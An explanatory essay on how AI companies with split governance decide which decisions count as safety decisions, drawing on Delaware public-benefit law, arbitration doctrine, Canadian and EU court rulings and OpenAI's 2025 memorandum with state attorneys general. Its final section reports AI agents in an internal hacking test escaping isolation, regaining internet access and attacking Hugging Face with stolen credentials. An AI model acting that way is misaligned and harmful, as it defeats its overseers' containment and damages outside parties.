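# Who decides whether a decision counts as a safety decision

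## What is split governance, and why does the label on a decision matter?

Split governance gives two bodies with different duties control over different classes of an organisation's decisions. The mission-bound body must decide by a stated purpose, such as safety. The profit-bound body must, or at least may, weigh the owners' financial interests. Some AI companies work this way, and banks and hospitals have versions of it.

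Suppose a company has built a new AI model and must choose between releasing it this week and releasing it after another month of tests. If the company treats this as a product launch, executives and directors will decide, and they may consider the revenue lost by waiting. If it treats the choice as a safety decision, people who must disregard the owners' returns will decide. The label may therefore change the release date, even though the model and the test results are the same.

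OpenAI faced a choice of this sort in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model gets that label if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it confirmed the label in *Path to Astra* (2026), wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, then a panel of four, can halt a release it finds unsafe. But both Astra announcements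 use "we" and name no board, committee or executive, so an outsider cannot tell from them who chose the delay or under what duty.

### What directors owe

A director's duty is the aim the law sets for the director's decisions. Much of American company law is Delaware law. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Nathan Cook (2026), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, restated the ordinary rule that directors must seek to raise the company's long-term value for its stockholders. They may look after customers, staff or the public only as a means to that end. A director of an ordinary company can still vote for the extra month of tests if the reason is to benefit the stockholders, for instance because a disaster might cost them more than the delay.

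Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a wider duty. A PBC is a for-profit company whose founding certificate states a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. Anthropic is a PBC, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes its stated benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The statute does not weight or rank the three considerations, so a PBC director may choose either the month of tests, at a real cost to the owners, or this week.

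Directors with a mission-only duty must not consider the owners' returns. OpenAI's directors have this duty on safety and security issues, where they "must solely consider the Mission", as quoted in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

A mission-only duty does not require a director to be cautious. Anthropic's own safety policy makes a mission-based argument against pausing, which is that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while less careful ones carried on, this "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A director bound to the mission could accept this argument and vote to release now. The director could also consider revenue as a means to the mission, since it pays for safety research. The duty limits which reasons a director may act on. A director who admits that the owners' returns tipped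 the vote has broken a mission-only duty, but not a balancing duty.

### How much room balancing leaves

Cook's ruling of 29 July 2026 is the best recent evidence on how much the balancing requirement constrains a board. It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. At that stage of the case, the court had to accept the stockholders' account as true. According to that account, the company needed $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to keep its promises to lenders. Two funds that already held about a quarter of the company's stock and nearly $109 million of its debt offered $20 million. In return, they could convert the debt into shares at $2.04 each, later raised to $2.25, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The funds would end up with nearly 85% of the company.

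A lawyer for MPower recommended a stockholder vote, and the chief executive agreed. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to object and ask for a vote. No vote took place. A special committee of three independent directors approved the deal in March 2025, and some of the stockholders sued.

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule called *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict their duty to balance. A court might still ask whether the balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. Cook named this possible test "PBC enhanced scrutiny" and left open whether it applies.

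Cook dismissed the case under a different provision, the statute's safe harbour. A PBC director who makes a balancing decision has met the duties owed to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook read that last condition as a ban on waste, which in Delaware means the company got essentially nothing for what it gave. MPower got cash it badly needed. The stockholders conceded that the committee was disinterested but complained that its advisers had searched poorly for a better offer. Price concerns only one of the three interests that directors must balance, and they alleged nothing about the other two.

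The ruling can prove only so much because the stockholders pleaded their case weakly. They argued only in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing at all, and they had never used their right to ask for the company's records. A better-prepared plaintiff might get further but would still face the statute's limits. Under the Delaware Code, unless a company's certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith when the directors have no conflict of interest, which in practice shields most of them from paying damages. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue to enforce balancing. The public benefit gives no legal claim to the people it is supposed to help.

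When a release decision moves from a mission-only duty to a balancing one, it becomes a matter of the directors' discretion, and outsiders can seldom overturn it. The owners therefore do not automatically get the outcome they want. If a PBC board reads the test results and has no conflict of interest, a stockholder lawsuit over its decision would probably fail, whether it releases this week or waits a month.

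### Four powers over the boundary

If the label has this much effect, it matters who applies it. Control over safety decisions involves four separate powers, which different people can hold.

Somebody writes the scope clause, which sets out which decisions belong to the mission-bound body. Drafters can define these decisions by topic, by threshold or by other means, and they usually do so before anyone has a particular decision in view. When a decision comes up, somebody, usually on the staff, makes the first call, an initial judgement on whether it falls under the clause. If the answer is yes, a referral to the mission-bound body follows. Somebody may have the power to challenge the first call. If the challenge leads to a dispute, whoever has the final say on scope settles which body the decision belongs to.

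Suppose the scope clause in a company's charter gives its safety committee complete authority over "releases that raise significant safety risks". A product manager judges that a new model is a minor upgrade and does not refer it to the committee. A safety researcher objects, but the company's chief lawyer sides with the product manager. The company releases the model without the committee's involvement, and someone reading the charter would not notice a problem.

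Courts and arbitrators have long dealt with this problem. An arbitrator is a private judge whose authority comes from a contract, and a party that expects to lose often argues that the contract doesn't cover the dispute. If every such objection had to go to a court first, either side could stall the case at will. Under a doctrine called competence-competence, a tribunal may therefore rule on its own jurisdiction, meaning whether it has the authority to decide the case.

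The model arbitration law of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, illustrates the doctrine and includes all four powers. The parties write the scope clause when they agree what to arbitrate. The tribunal rules first on its own jurisdiction. A party that thinks the tribunal has no jurisdiction must object no later than its statement of defence, and a party that thinks the tribunal is exceeding its authority must object as soon as the matter comes up. A party that knows of a breach and carries on without objecting in time loses the right to object. If the tribunal rules at the outset that it has jurisdiction, either side has thirty days to ask a court to decide, and nobody can appeal the court's ruling. The tribunal may continue the case in the meantime.

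The arbitration model is an imperfect fit for companies in one important respect. That thirty-day route to a court is open when a tribunal claims a case, but the same article gives no matching route to a party who thinks the tribunal wrongly turned one away. The rule therefore guards against a tribunal taking cases it shouldn't, while the more worrying mistake in split governance is often that a safety decision never reaches the safety body. Parties to an arbitration also know that it is happening, whereas a committee may not hear about a first call and so cannot object to it.

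Competence-competence answers a regress in which a dispute can lead to another dispute about who should decide it. In *Coinbase v. Suski* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that two parties can disagree about the merits of their dispute, about whether they agreed to arbitrate it, and about who should decide whether they agreed. The case added a fourth disagreement, over which of two contracts governed. The user agreement of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, sent the question of who decides to an arbitrator, but the rules of a sweepstake it ran gave California's courts sole jurisdiction over disputes about the promotion. The justices held unanimously that a court must decide which contract governed.

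The same series of disputes can arise inside a company. People can disagree about whether to release the model, whether that is a safety decision, who decides whether it is one, and, where a charter and a committee's terms of reference conflict, which document governs. In Coinbase, a court outside both contracts could settle the question. France has a separate court to decide whether a case belongs to its ordinary judges or its administrative ones. A company can name somebody to settle such disputes, either one of the two bodies or an outsider. If it names nobody, whoever can act while the others are still arguing will tend to decide the outcome.

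### Formal and real authority

Someone can hold one of these powers on paper without being able to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and modelled how different people can end up holding each. A principal (a board, say) and an agent (its managers) face several possible projects that look alike until somebody studies them. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and each must put in more effort to raise that probability. An informed principal picks the project she prefers. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because choosing blindly could turn out far worse. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

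When the principal holds formal authority, her expected payoff is

$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

Here *B* is the profit from her favourite project, *g_P(E)* is the cost of her effort, and α, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of *B* she can expect when the agent's favourite goes ahead instead. The middle part of the formula covers the cases where the agent has real authority. Suppose a board can always overrule its staff, but it learns the facts one time in ten and the staff learn them nine times in ten. The board then makes its own choice in 10% of cases, the staff's choice prevails in 81%, and nothing happens in the other 9%.

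Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority downwards, and two of them apply to safety committees. The first is overload. A principal with too many matters under her formal authority has little time to study each, and endorses projects she would otherwise have rejected. A very broad scope clause could overload a mission-bound body in this way, giving it formal authority over more decisions but real authority over fewer. The second is urgency. In the paper's example, outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis arrives usually have to accept it. A committee that first hears of a model in the week of its release is in much the same position.

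The model fits split governance imperfectly. It assumes that the agent's favourite project always leaves the principal better off than doing nothing. A safety committee cannot assume that about a release, so it has a reason to refuse what it does not understand, if it is willing to keep refusing. The model also assumes that every proposal reaches the principal before anyone acts on it. Staff who first decide whether something counts as a safety decision can keep it from reaching the committee, which gives them more power than the formula implies.

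Strengthening the mission-bound committee's veto to fix this could also leave it knowing less about the releases it has the right to stop. Aghion and Tirole found that when an agent's aims differ enough from its principal's, the agent may tell a principal with formal authority less than it would tell one without, for fear of what she would do with the information.

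## How can the line between safety and business be written down?

The people who draft a scope clause can name particular decisions, name a subject, set a number, ask about effects, or let the safety committee choose for itself. To compare these wordings, suppose an AI company runs its own hazard test, which scores a model from 0 to 100 on how much it would help someone planning an attack. The company's current model scores 70 and its unreleased one scores 85. It has five decisions to make:

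- Release date: whether to release the new model this week or after another month of tests.
- Usage limit: whether to let customers send the current model ten times as many requests a day.
- Computing power: whether to cut safety research's share of the company's chips from 20% to 10%.
- Military contract: whether to sell an army the current model for planning supply routes.
- Dismissal: whether to dismiss a safety researcher who, according to managers, mishandled confidential information.

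### Five wordings

A drafter might name particular decisions: "The safety committee decides when to release a new model, whether to sell to armed forces, and how to amend the safety policy." *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) offers candidates for such a list. It describes a board that could oversee model releases and research publications, and advise directors on research priorities, commercial strategy, military partnerships and new investors.

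The specimen covers the release date and the military contract but leaves out the other three decisions. Adding research priorities to its list would probably bring in the computing share, and adding commercial strategy might bring in the usage limit. But Schuett and colleagues propose both as topics for advice. A committee can advise on commercial strategy without causing much delay, but if every commercial plan needed its consent, it would be running the company.

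A subject-matter standard, such as "The safety committee decides all safety issues," is shorter. OpenAI uses this kind of wording. Under this standard, an executive can call the release date a product launch, the usage limit a customer-service matter, the computing share a budget matter, the military contract a sale and the dismissal a personnel matter. A safety researcher can answer in all five cases that the decision changes how much harm the models might do.

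OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, and the two sides disagreed about whether the dismissals concerned safety. Two of the researchers had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a serious security incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups that their firing bore "directly" on safety oversight. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator examining the incident. OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons when Forlini (2026) wrote *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over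 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Both sides could be right, because the term "safety issue" does not specify whether a decision should be classified by its reason or its consequences. A company may dismiss someone purely for breaking information rules and still make the remaining researchers afraid to talk to evaluators.

A numerical trigger avoids that argument: "The safety committee decides any release or sale of a model that scores above 80 on the hazard test." The new model scores 85, so the clause covers its release date. The usage limit and the military contract concern the current model, which scores 70, so they fall outside the clause. So do computing shares and dismissals, which have no score. Even people who distrust each other will agree on these results once they have the test score. But the score doesn't measure what customers do with the model. The army could switch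 the current model from planning supply routes to choosing targets, and the score would still be 70.

An effects test classifies decisions by their consequences, as in "The safety committee decides anything that could significantly affect the safety of the company's models." A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule uses nearly the same words for medical devices. The manufacturer of certain devices already on sale must notify the agency of a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", and may not sell the changed device until the agency clears it. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) says that words such as "significant" sometimes lead the agency and manufacturers to different interpretations. It replaced the agency's first guidance on the rule, issued in 1997, and has more than seventy pages, including flowcharts and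 worked examples.

Some of that guidance would carry over to an AI company. The FDA counts improvements as well as harms, so a manufacturer cannot skip review by saying that a change makes the device safer. It also tells manufacturers to look for side effects, such as a new sterilisation method that might alter the device's material. The specimen, read this way, covers the release date. It also covers the computing share, because an executive who claimed that halving safety research could not significantly affect safety would have to explain why the company pays for it.

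The usage limit is harder. Ten times as many requests could give a malicious customer ten times as much help, but whether that is "significant" depends on what the model can do. The military contract is in dispute because the model itself stays the same. The FDA's rule deals with this by treating a major change in a device's intended use as a separate ground for review, and a company could copy that. The dismissal remains in dispute because its effect on safety depends on how the other researchers react.

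The last option is a self-defining clause: "The safety committee decides any matter that it resolves to take up." This gives the committee the final say on both its scope and the decision itself. Arbitrators also rule on their own jurisdiction, but a court can check them, and this clause provides no such check. Owners may dislike a clause that puts every commercial decision within the committee's reach, and they may respond by pressing for members who take up very little. The committee must also hear about a decision early enough to change it, which is difficult with dismissals. According to Forlini, Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

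| Decision | Named list | Subject-matter standard | Numerical trigger | Effects test | Self-defining clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Covered | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered if the committee takes it up |
| Usage limit | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed | Covered if the committee takes it up |
| Computing power | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the committee takes it up |
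| Military contract | Covered | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed | Covered if the committee takes it up |
| Dismissal | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed | Covered only if the committee hears in time |

These results depend on the specimens, any of which a drafter could improve. For example, a list could name usage limits. But the drafter would have to think of them first, and they are the sort of routine setting that drafters overlook.

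### Who gets the decisions that nobody thought of

The residual clause assigns the decisions that the scope clause doesn't cover. A typical one would read, "All other decisions belong to the board of directors." In Delaware, a charter without a residual clause has much the same effect, because state corporate law puts the company's business under the board's management.

If the board keeps every decision not assigned to the safety committee, that default settles most unforeseen cases. A list will not include a decision that nobody foresaw, and nobody will have set a numerical trigger for a risk they never thought to measure, so under either method the decision goes straight to the board. Under a subject-matter standard or an effects test, someone can argue that the decision belongs to the committee, but the board can usually act until that person wins the argument. A self-defining clause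 lets the committee claim the decision without an argument, but the board keeps it if the committee does nothing.

One example is the incident that the OpenAI researchers had investigated. In July 2026, as Chan recounts, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Running agents in an internal test is neither a release nor a sale, so if OpenAI had used the specimen list or the specimen trigger, the decision to run that test would have fallen to whoever held the residue.

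A drafter can also reverse the clause: "All decisions belong to the safety committee except pricing, marketing, premises, and the hiring and dismissal of staff." The committee would then get the internal test and the computing share, because neither is an exception. The board would get the dismissal. Executives would probably describe the usage limit as part of pricing, so the argument would move to what the exceptions mean. The committee would also get many decisions that have little to do with safety, which is the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe.

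Canada's constitution shows that a residual clause can expand. It divides subjects between the federal Parliament and the provinces, and also lets Parliament make laws for "peace, order and good government". That power covers emergencies, matters of national concern and gaps in the division of powers, according to the law firm BD&P's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds the Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act*. In 2021, the Supreme Court relied on this power to uphold a national carbon-pricing law by six votes to three. The ruling restated the national-concern test so that Parliament can legislate on matters that were previously provincial, according to the law firm Torys' *Supreme Court upholds Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021). A company board that holds the residual powers could make a similar argument, especially if the safety committee's powers are vaguely worded.

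### How courts classify a measure with two purposes

A release date has both a safety purpose and a commercial one, as do most of the other test decisions. Courts that enforce a division of powers often face measures with two purposes, and they have developed ways to classify them.

In the European Union, how a decision is classified can determine whether a single government can veto it. The Council, where ministers from the member states meet, usually settles the EU's position under an international agreement by qualified majority, but it needs unanimity when the matter belongs to foreign and security policy. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarised a dispute over a partnership agreement with Armenia in *The Court of Justice annuls the decisions of the Council* (2021). The Council had to settle the EU's position on the rules of procedure for the committees that would run the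 agreement. It split this position into two decisions, adopting the part on transport, trade and development by qualified majority and the part on foreign and security policy by unanimity. The European Commission asked the court to annul both.

The court annulled the Council's decisions. It held that the label must rest on objective factors that a court can review, including the measure's aim and content. If a measure has two purposes and one is incidental, the main purpose determines the label. The Armenia agreement mentioned security in only a few provisions, and most of those declared intentions without a programme of action. The conflict in Nagorno-Karabakh was part of the background, but the agreement contained no concrete measure to address it. Ghazaryan (2022) notes that the court's Advocate General, who gives it an independent opinion, also discussed a "centre of gravity" test that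 uses quantitative and qualitative criteria. The Council could have split its decision only if the agreement had contained distinct components. To avoid legal uncertainty, the court left the annulled decisions in effect until the Council replaced them.

An advantage of this method is that a company using it would usually give each mixed decision to one body. It could not give the release date to the board and the tests to the safety committee, because choosing the date also means choosing how much testing to do. But the method could give safety too little weight. The main aim of the military contract is to earn money, and its limits on how the army may use the model might fill one page out of sixty. A court following the Armenia ruling could well call those limits incidental, even if most of the danger depended on them.

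Canadian courts look for a law's "pith and substance", or essential character, and give more explicit weight to effects. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Murray-Hall v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2023) concerned Quebec's ban on growing cannabis at home. A federal law of 2018 had made it a crime to grow more than four plants. Quebec banned growing even one, with fines of $250 to $750. Only Parliament can make criminal law, and Janick Murray-Hall argued that Quebec was trying to bring back a crime that Parliament had repealed.

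The court first worked out what the ban was for and then asked which government had power over that subject. It read the whole Quebec statute, which gave a state company a monopoly on cannabis sales, and the debates in Quebec's legislature. It also considered the ban's legal and practical effects, one of which was to push buyers towards the state's shops. It concluded that the ban existed to make the monopoly work and so protect public health. That purpose was within Quebec's powers, so the court upheld the ban.

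Murray-Hall had also called the ban "colourable", the term for a law that appears to deal with a subject its makers have the power to regulate but really deals with one they don't. A Quebec minister had complained that the federal government had imposed legalisation unilaterally. The Supreme Court of Canada found such remarks far from enough to show that the ban was colourable. It contrasted them with a 1993 case about a Nova Scotia law against abortions outside hospitals. Legislators in that case had openly treated free-standing clinics as a "public evil" to eliminate, and had hardly discussed the health-care concerns the law was supposed to address.

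The same inquiry would suit the dismissal. Someone applying it would look beyond the managers' stated reason to the messages they exchanged beforehand and to the dismissal's effect on the researcher's colleagues. But Canadian courts presume that a law is valid and make the challenger prove otherwise. If a company also adopted that presumption, a dismissed researcher without access to internal messages would usually lose.

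### Would it work to make both bodies approve?

The cannabis ruling also relied on the "double aspect" doctrine, which lets both levels of government legislate on a matter with federal and provincial sides. Parliament can treat cannabis as a criminal matter, while Quebec treats it as a matter of health and trade. A company could adapt this idea and stop looking for a decision's main purpose. Its charter might say, "A decision that affects both safety and the company's finances needs the approval of the safety committee and the board."

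A dual-approval rule goes further than Canadian law, which lets two governments act separately without agreeing. But the result is similar for bans. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the federal exemption for four plants gave nobody a right to grow them, so a person in Quebec may grow a plant only if neither government forbids it. Either body could likewise block the company from releasing a model under a dual-approval rule.

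That could work for the release date and the military contract. If the two bodies disagree, the company holds the model back or declines the sale, which costs money but leaves things roughly as they were. The computing share is different because the company has to divide its computing somehow even while the two bodies disagree. If the committee insists on 20% and the board on 10%, the company needs a tie-break, such as keeping last year's share. Canada has a tie-break for conflicts between federal and provincial laws. The federal law prevails if nobody can obey both at once, or if the provincial law frustrates the federal law's purpose, and the courts demand strong proof of either.

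Dual approval can also weaken the safety committee. Suppose the company has released a model and the committee then finds a dangerous flaw in it. Withdrawing the model would affect both safety and revenue, so it would need both approvals, and the board could block it. A better rule would require both bodies to approve a risky step but let either one stop or reverse it.

The main objection is that almost every decision would then need two approvals. At an AI company, a price cut brings in more users, some of them malicious, and a hiring freeze may leave the security team short-staffed. The Court of Justice of the European Union saw a similar danger in the Armenia case. It reasoned that if a development agreement needed a second legal basis whenever it touched on another field, the ordinary procedure for such agreements would in practice lose its substance. In a company, the board would have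 few decisions left to make alone, and both bodies would have little time to study the ones they shared. Another problem, raised by Schuett and colleagues, is that other teams may come to rely on an added reviewer and assess risks less thoroughly themselves.

A threshold would reduce the number of decisions that need dual approval. In Canada, courts treat a matter as having a double aspect only if the federal and provincial governments both have a "compelling" interest in it. The FDA requires manufacturers to notify it only of significant changes, but they must still review, approve and document smaller ones and show investigators the records on request. A company could likewise reserve dual approval for significant decisions and give the safety committee access to records of the rest. But executives and the committee could disagree about which decisions are significant, just as manufacturers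 and the FDA have disagreed about changes.

The objection therefore rules out a general requirement of dual approval, but a short list of decisions that need both approvals could still work. It would make sense to list new releases and military contracts, since the company can safely do nothing while the two bodies argue. The usage limit would still need only the board's approval unless someone had listed it in advance.

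## How do OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line?

OpenAI applies one set of rules to decisions about "safety and security issues" and another to all other decisions, so somebody has to classify each decision. Anthropic mostly avoids this step by letting an independent trust choose a majority of its directors, who decide safety and business matters together.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Under the structure it had from 2019, the charitable mission came before profit in every decision, so OpenAI did not need to separate safety decisions from others. In December 2024, it proposed to turn its business into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, reviewed the plan, and OpenAI agreed to a compromise. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the PBC, but the mission would override profit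 only on safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee, calls this a "significant downgrade" from the old structure but a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI, dated 27 October 2025. Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

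### What the memorandum covers

Three paragraphs of the memorandum define the safety side of the line, and they do not all cover the same decisions.

Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when dealing with "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The wording is broad, since an issue only has to concern safety or security and relate to OpenAI.

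The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the nonprofit's board, oversees OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. Under paragraph 9, a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. The right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" (the restructuring).

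Under paragraph 11, the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It can therefore stop the release of a model with a low hazard score. If its power depended on a numerical trigger, the executives would make that decision.

A decision can fall under paragraph 8 without falling under paragraph 9. Suppose the PBC's directors accept that selling a model to an army is a safety issue, and they consider only the mission when they vote. They could still argue that a sale is not a process or practice for developing or deploying models, so they don't need the committee's approval. Lobbying raises a similar difficulty. A company's profits and its mission may conflict over a proposed safety law, and Not For Private Gain criticized the mission-only duty for not explicitly covering lobbying.

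Paragraph 8 also has a gap, because it applies only to directors. It doesn't cover an engineer who raises a usage limit or restarts a test, and most such decisions never reach a board.

The reference to earlier practice stops OpenAI from giving the committee less power than it had before October 2025. But if the committee had never approved internal tests before then, OpenAI could argue that the committee has no right to approve them now. Outsiders cannot judge that argument because they do not know what the earlier practice was.

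### Who decides what is a safety issue

Under paragraph 8, safety issues include "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members when they act in that role. If the committee objects to a cut in safety research's share of the company's chips, its objection is therefore a safety issue, and the PBC's directors must respond with only the mission in mind. An executive could reply that the committee has no authority over budgets, so its members were not acting in their role when they objected. The committee's authority covers actions "relating to safety and security", so settling the dispute requires first deciding whether the cut relates to safety, which the definition was supposed to make clear.

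The wording is only partly circular. The word "including" leaves room for safety issues that the committee has never taken up, and the committee's authority rests separately on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. The wording also helps the committee in doubtful cases, because the committee can strengthen its claim to a matter by taking it up, although it has to hear about the matter first.

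The memorandum does not give anyone the final say on what counts as a safety issue. Paragraph 13 does settle a similar question. It requires the PBC to lend the nonprofit staff, technology and other support without charge, and if the two cannot agree on what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the view of the nonprofit's board "shall control". The memorandum has no matching sentence about safety issues. One may have seemed unnecessary because the nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors, or the point may have been left to the contract on the approval right.

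Under paragraph 24, disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A judge might have to define a "safety and security issue" if, for example, the attorney general accused OpenAI of passing off safety decisions as business ones. But the only parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so a safety researcher who disagrees with an initial decision about what counts as a safety issue has no obvious way to bring the case. A court would also rarely rule before a disputed release went ahead.

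OpenAI has not published the documents most likely to fill these gaps: the 2024 resolution, the contract on the approval right, and the agreement on staff and support. California's attorney general is entitled to the contract and to advance notice of any material change in the committee's authority, so one outside official can check the wording. The PBC's certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain cites for the mission-only duty, is public, but it repeats the phrase without specifying who interprets it.

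The memorandum also requires the PBC to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to explain in the first report how it interprets "safety and security". OpenAI had not published a report by then and seems not to have done so since, although a year has passed.

### Directors with two roles

If the boards disagreed about scope, the nonprofit's board would have strong leverage because it can remove the PBC's directors. In early September 2026, however, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they would have been on both sides of the dispute. When meeting as the PBC's board, they must balance the stockholders' interests against the mission on ordinary product decisions but disregard those interests entirely on safety decisions. The memorandum requires them to take yearly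 training on their duties to each board.

The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. The memorandum bars the chair from the PBC's board but lets him attend all its meetings and see any safety information it receives. The committee had four members when Fortune described it in 2025, so the other three must have held both roles.

One advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend the PBC's meetings hear about new products early. A committee that learns the facts late has little real authority, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. But directors can pass on only what staff have told them, so if employees do not report a problem to either board, Kolter will not learn of it by attending meetings.

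The second nonprofit-only director is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC, and observe the PBC's board without a vote. He kept his government post but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

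He was appointed on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for a second such director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts two nonprofit-only directors out of 11 and calls this the "bare minimum". The change matters more on the SSC because, if the other members stayed, two of its five members now have no duty to the PBC's stockholders.

Critics also point to financial conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July 2026 run banks that are OpenAI customers. The PBC's board decides which of its own members count as independent. The nonprofit also has a financial interest, because it held 26% of the PBC at the restructuring, then worth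 about $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this reward could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. A duty to consider only the mission forbids the committee to favour the stockholders, but a member might sincerely count the reward as a reason to release a model, because the nonprofit could spend the money on its mission.

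The other stockholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit used its 26% to protect a director, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would have to go against that director. This makes such a removal unlikely, but the nonprofit's stake shrinks as the company issues more shares.

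The SSC's biggest practical weakness may be its lack of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. In court, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Paragraph 13 would entitle the nonprofit's board to more help, but only if the board asks for it.

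### When the committee has acted

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. The company had not pushed back, he said, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes.

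The testimony shows that OpenAI was sending at least some models to the committee before release, and that the committee could delay a release by asking a question, without a formal order. In the quoted passages, Kolter did not identify the models or explain the delays. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accepted the committee's authority, or that the delays it asked for mattered little to them.

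Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group first decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The SSC's power under paragraph 11 is especially useful here because the committee can halt a release even if the group has judged it acceptable. Astra was the first model OpenAI confirmed had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI had promised in the framework to update it with suitable safeguards before any model reached that level, but had not done so when it designated Astra. Its staff were therefore choosing the safeguards while deciding whether they were sufficient.

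In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, but the new framework largely covers models it releases to others. OpenAI can face penalties in California of up to $1 million for each violation of the new framework. The critics call it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI kept the older framework in force and applied it to Astra. The difference in coverage matters for tests run only on the company's own computers, and one such test led to OpenAI's most serious known incident.

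### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models in the spring and summer of 2026. It meant to keep the AI agents in these tests apart from each other and from the internet. By 12 May, agents were exchanging messages. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests on 7 July.

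The agents regained access to the internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, stealing credentials and copying private code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July. Not For Private Gain assembled this chronology from OpenAI's reports, a conference talk and press coverage.

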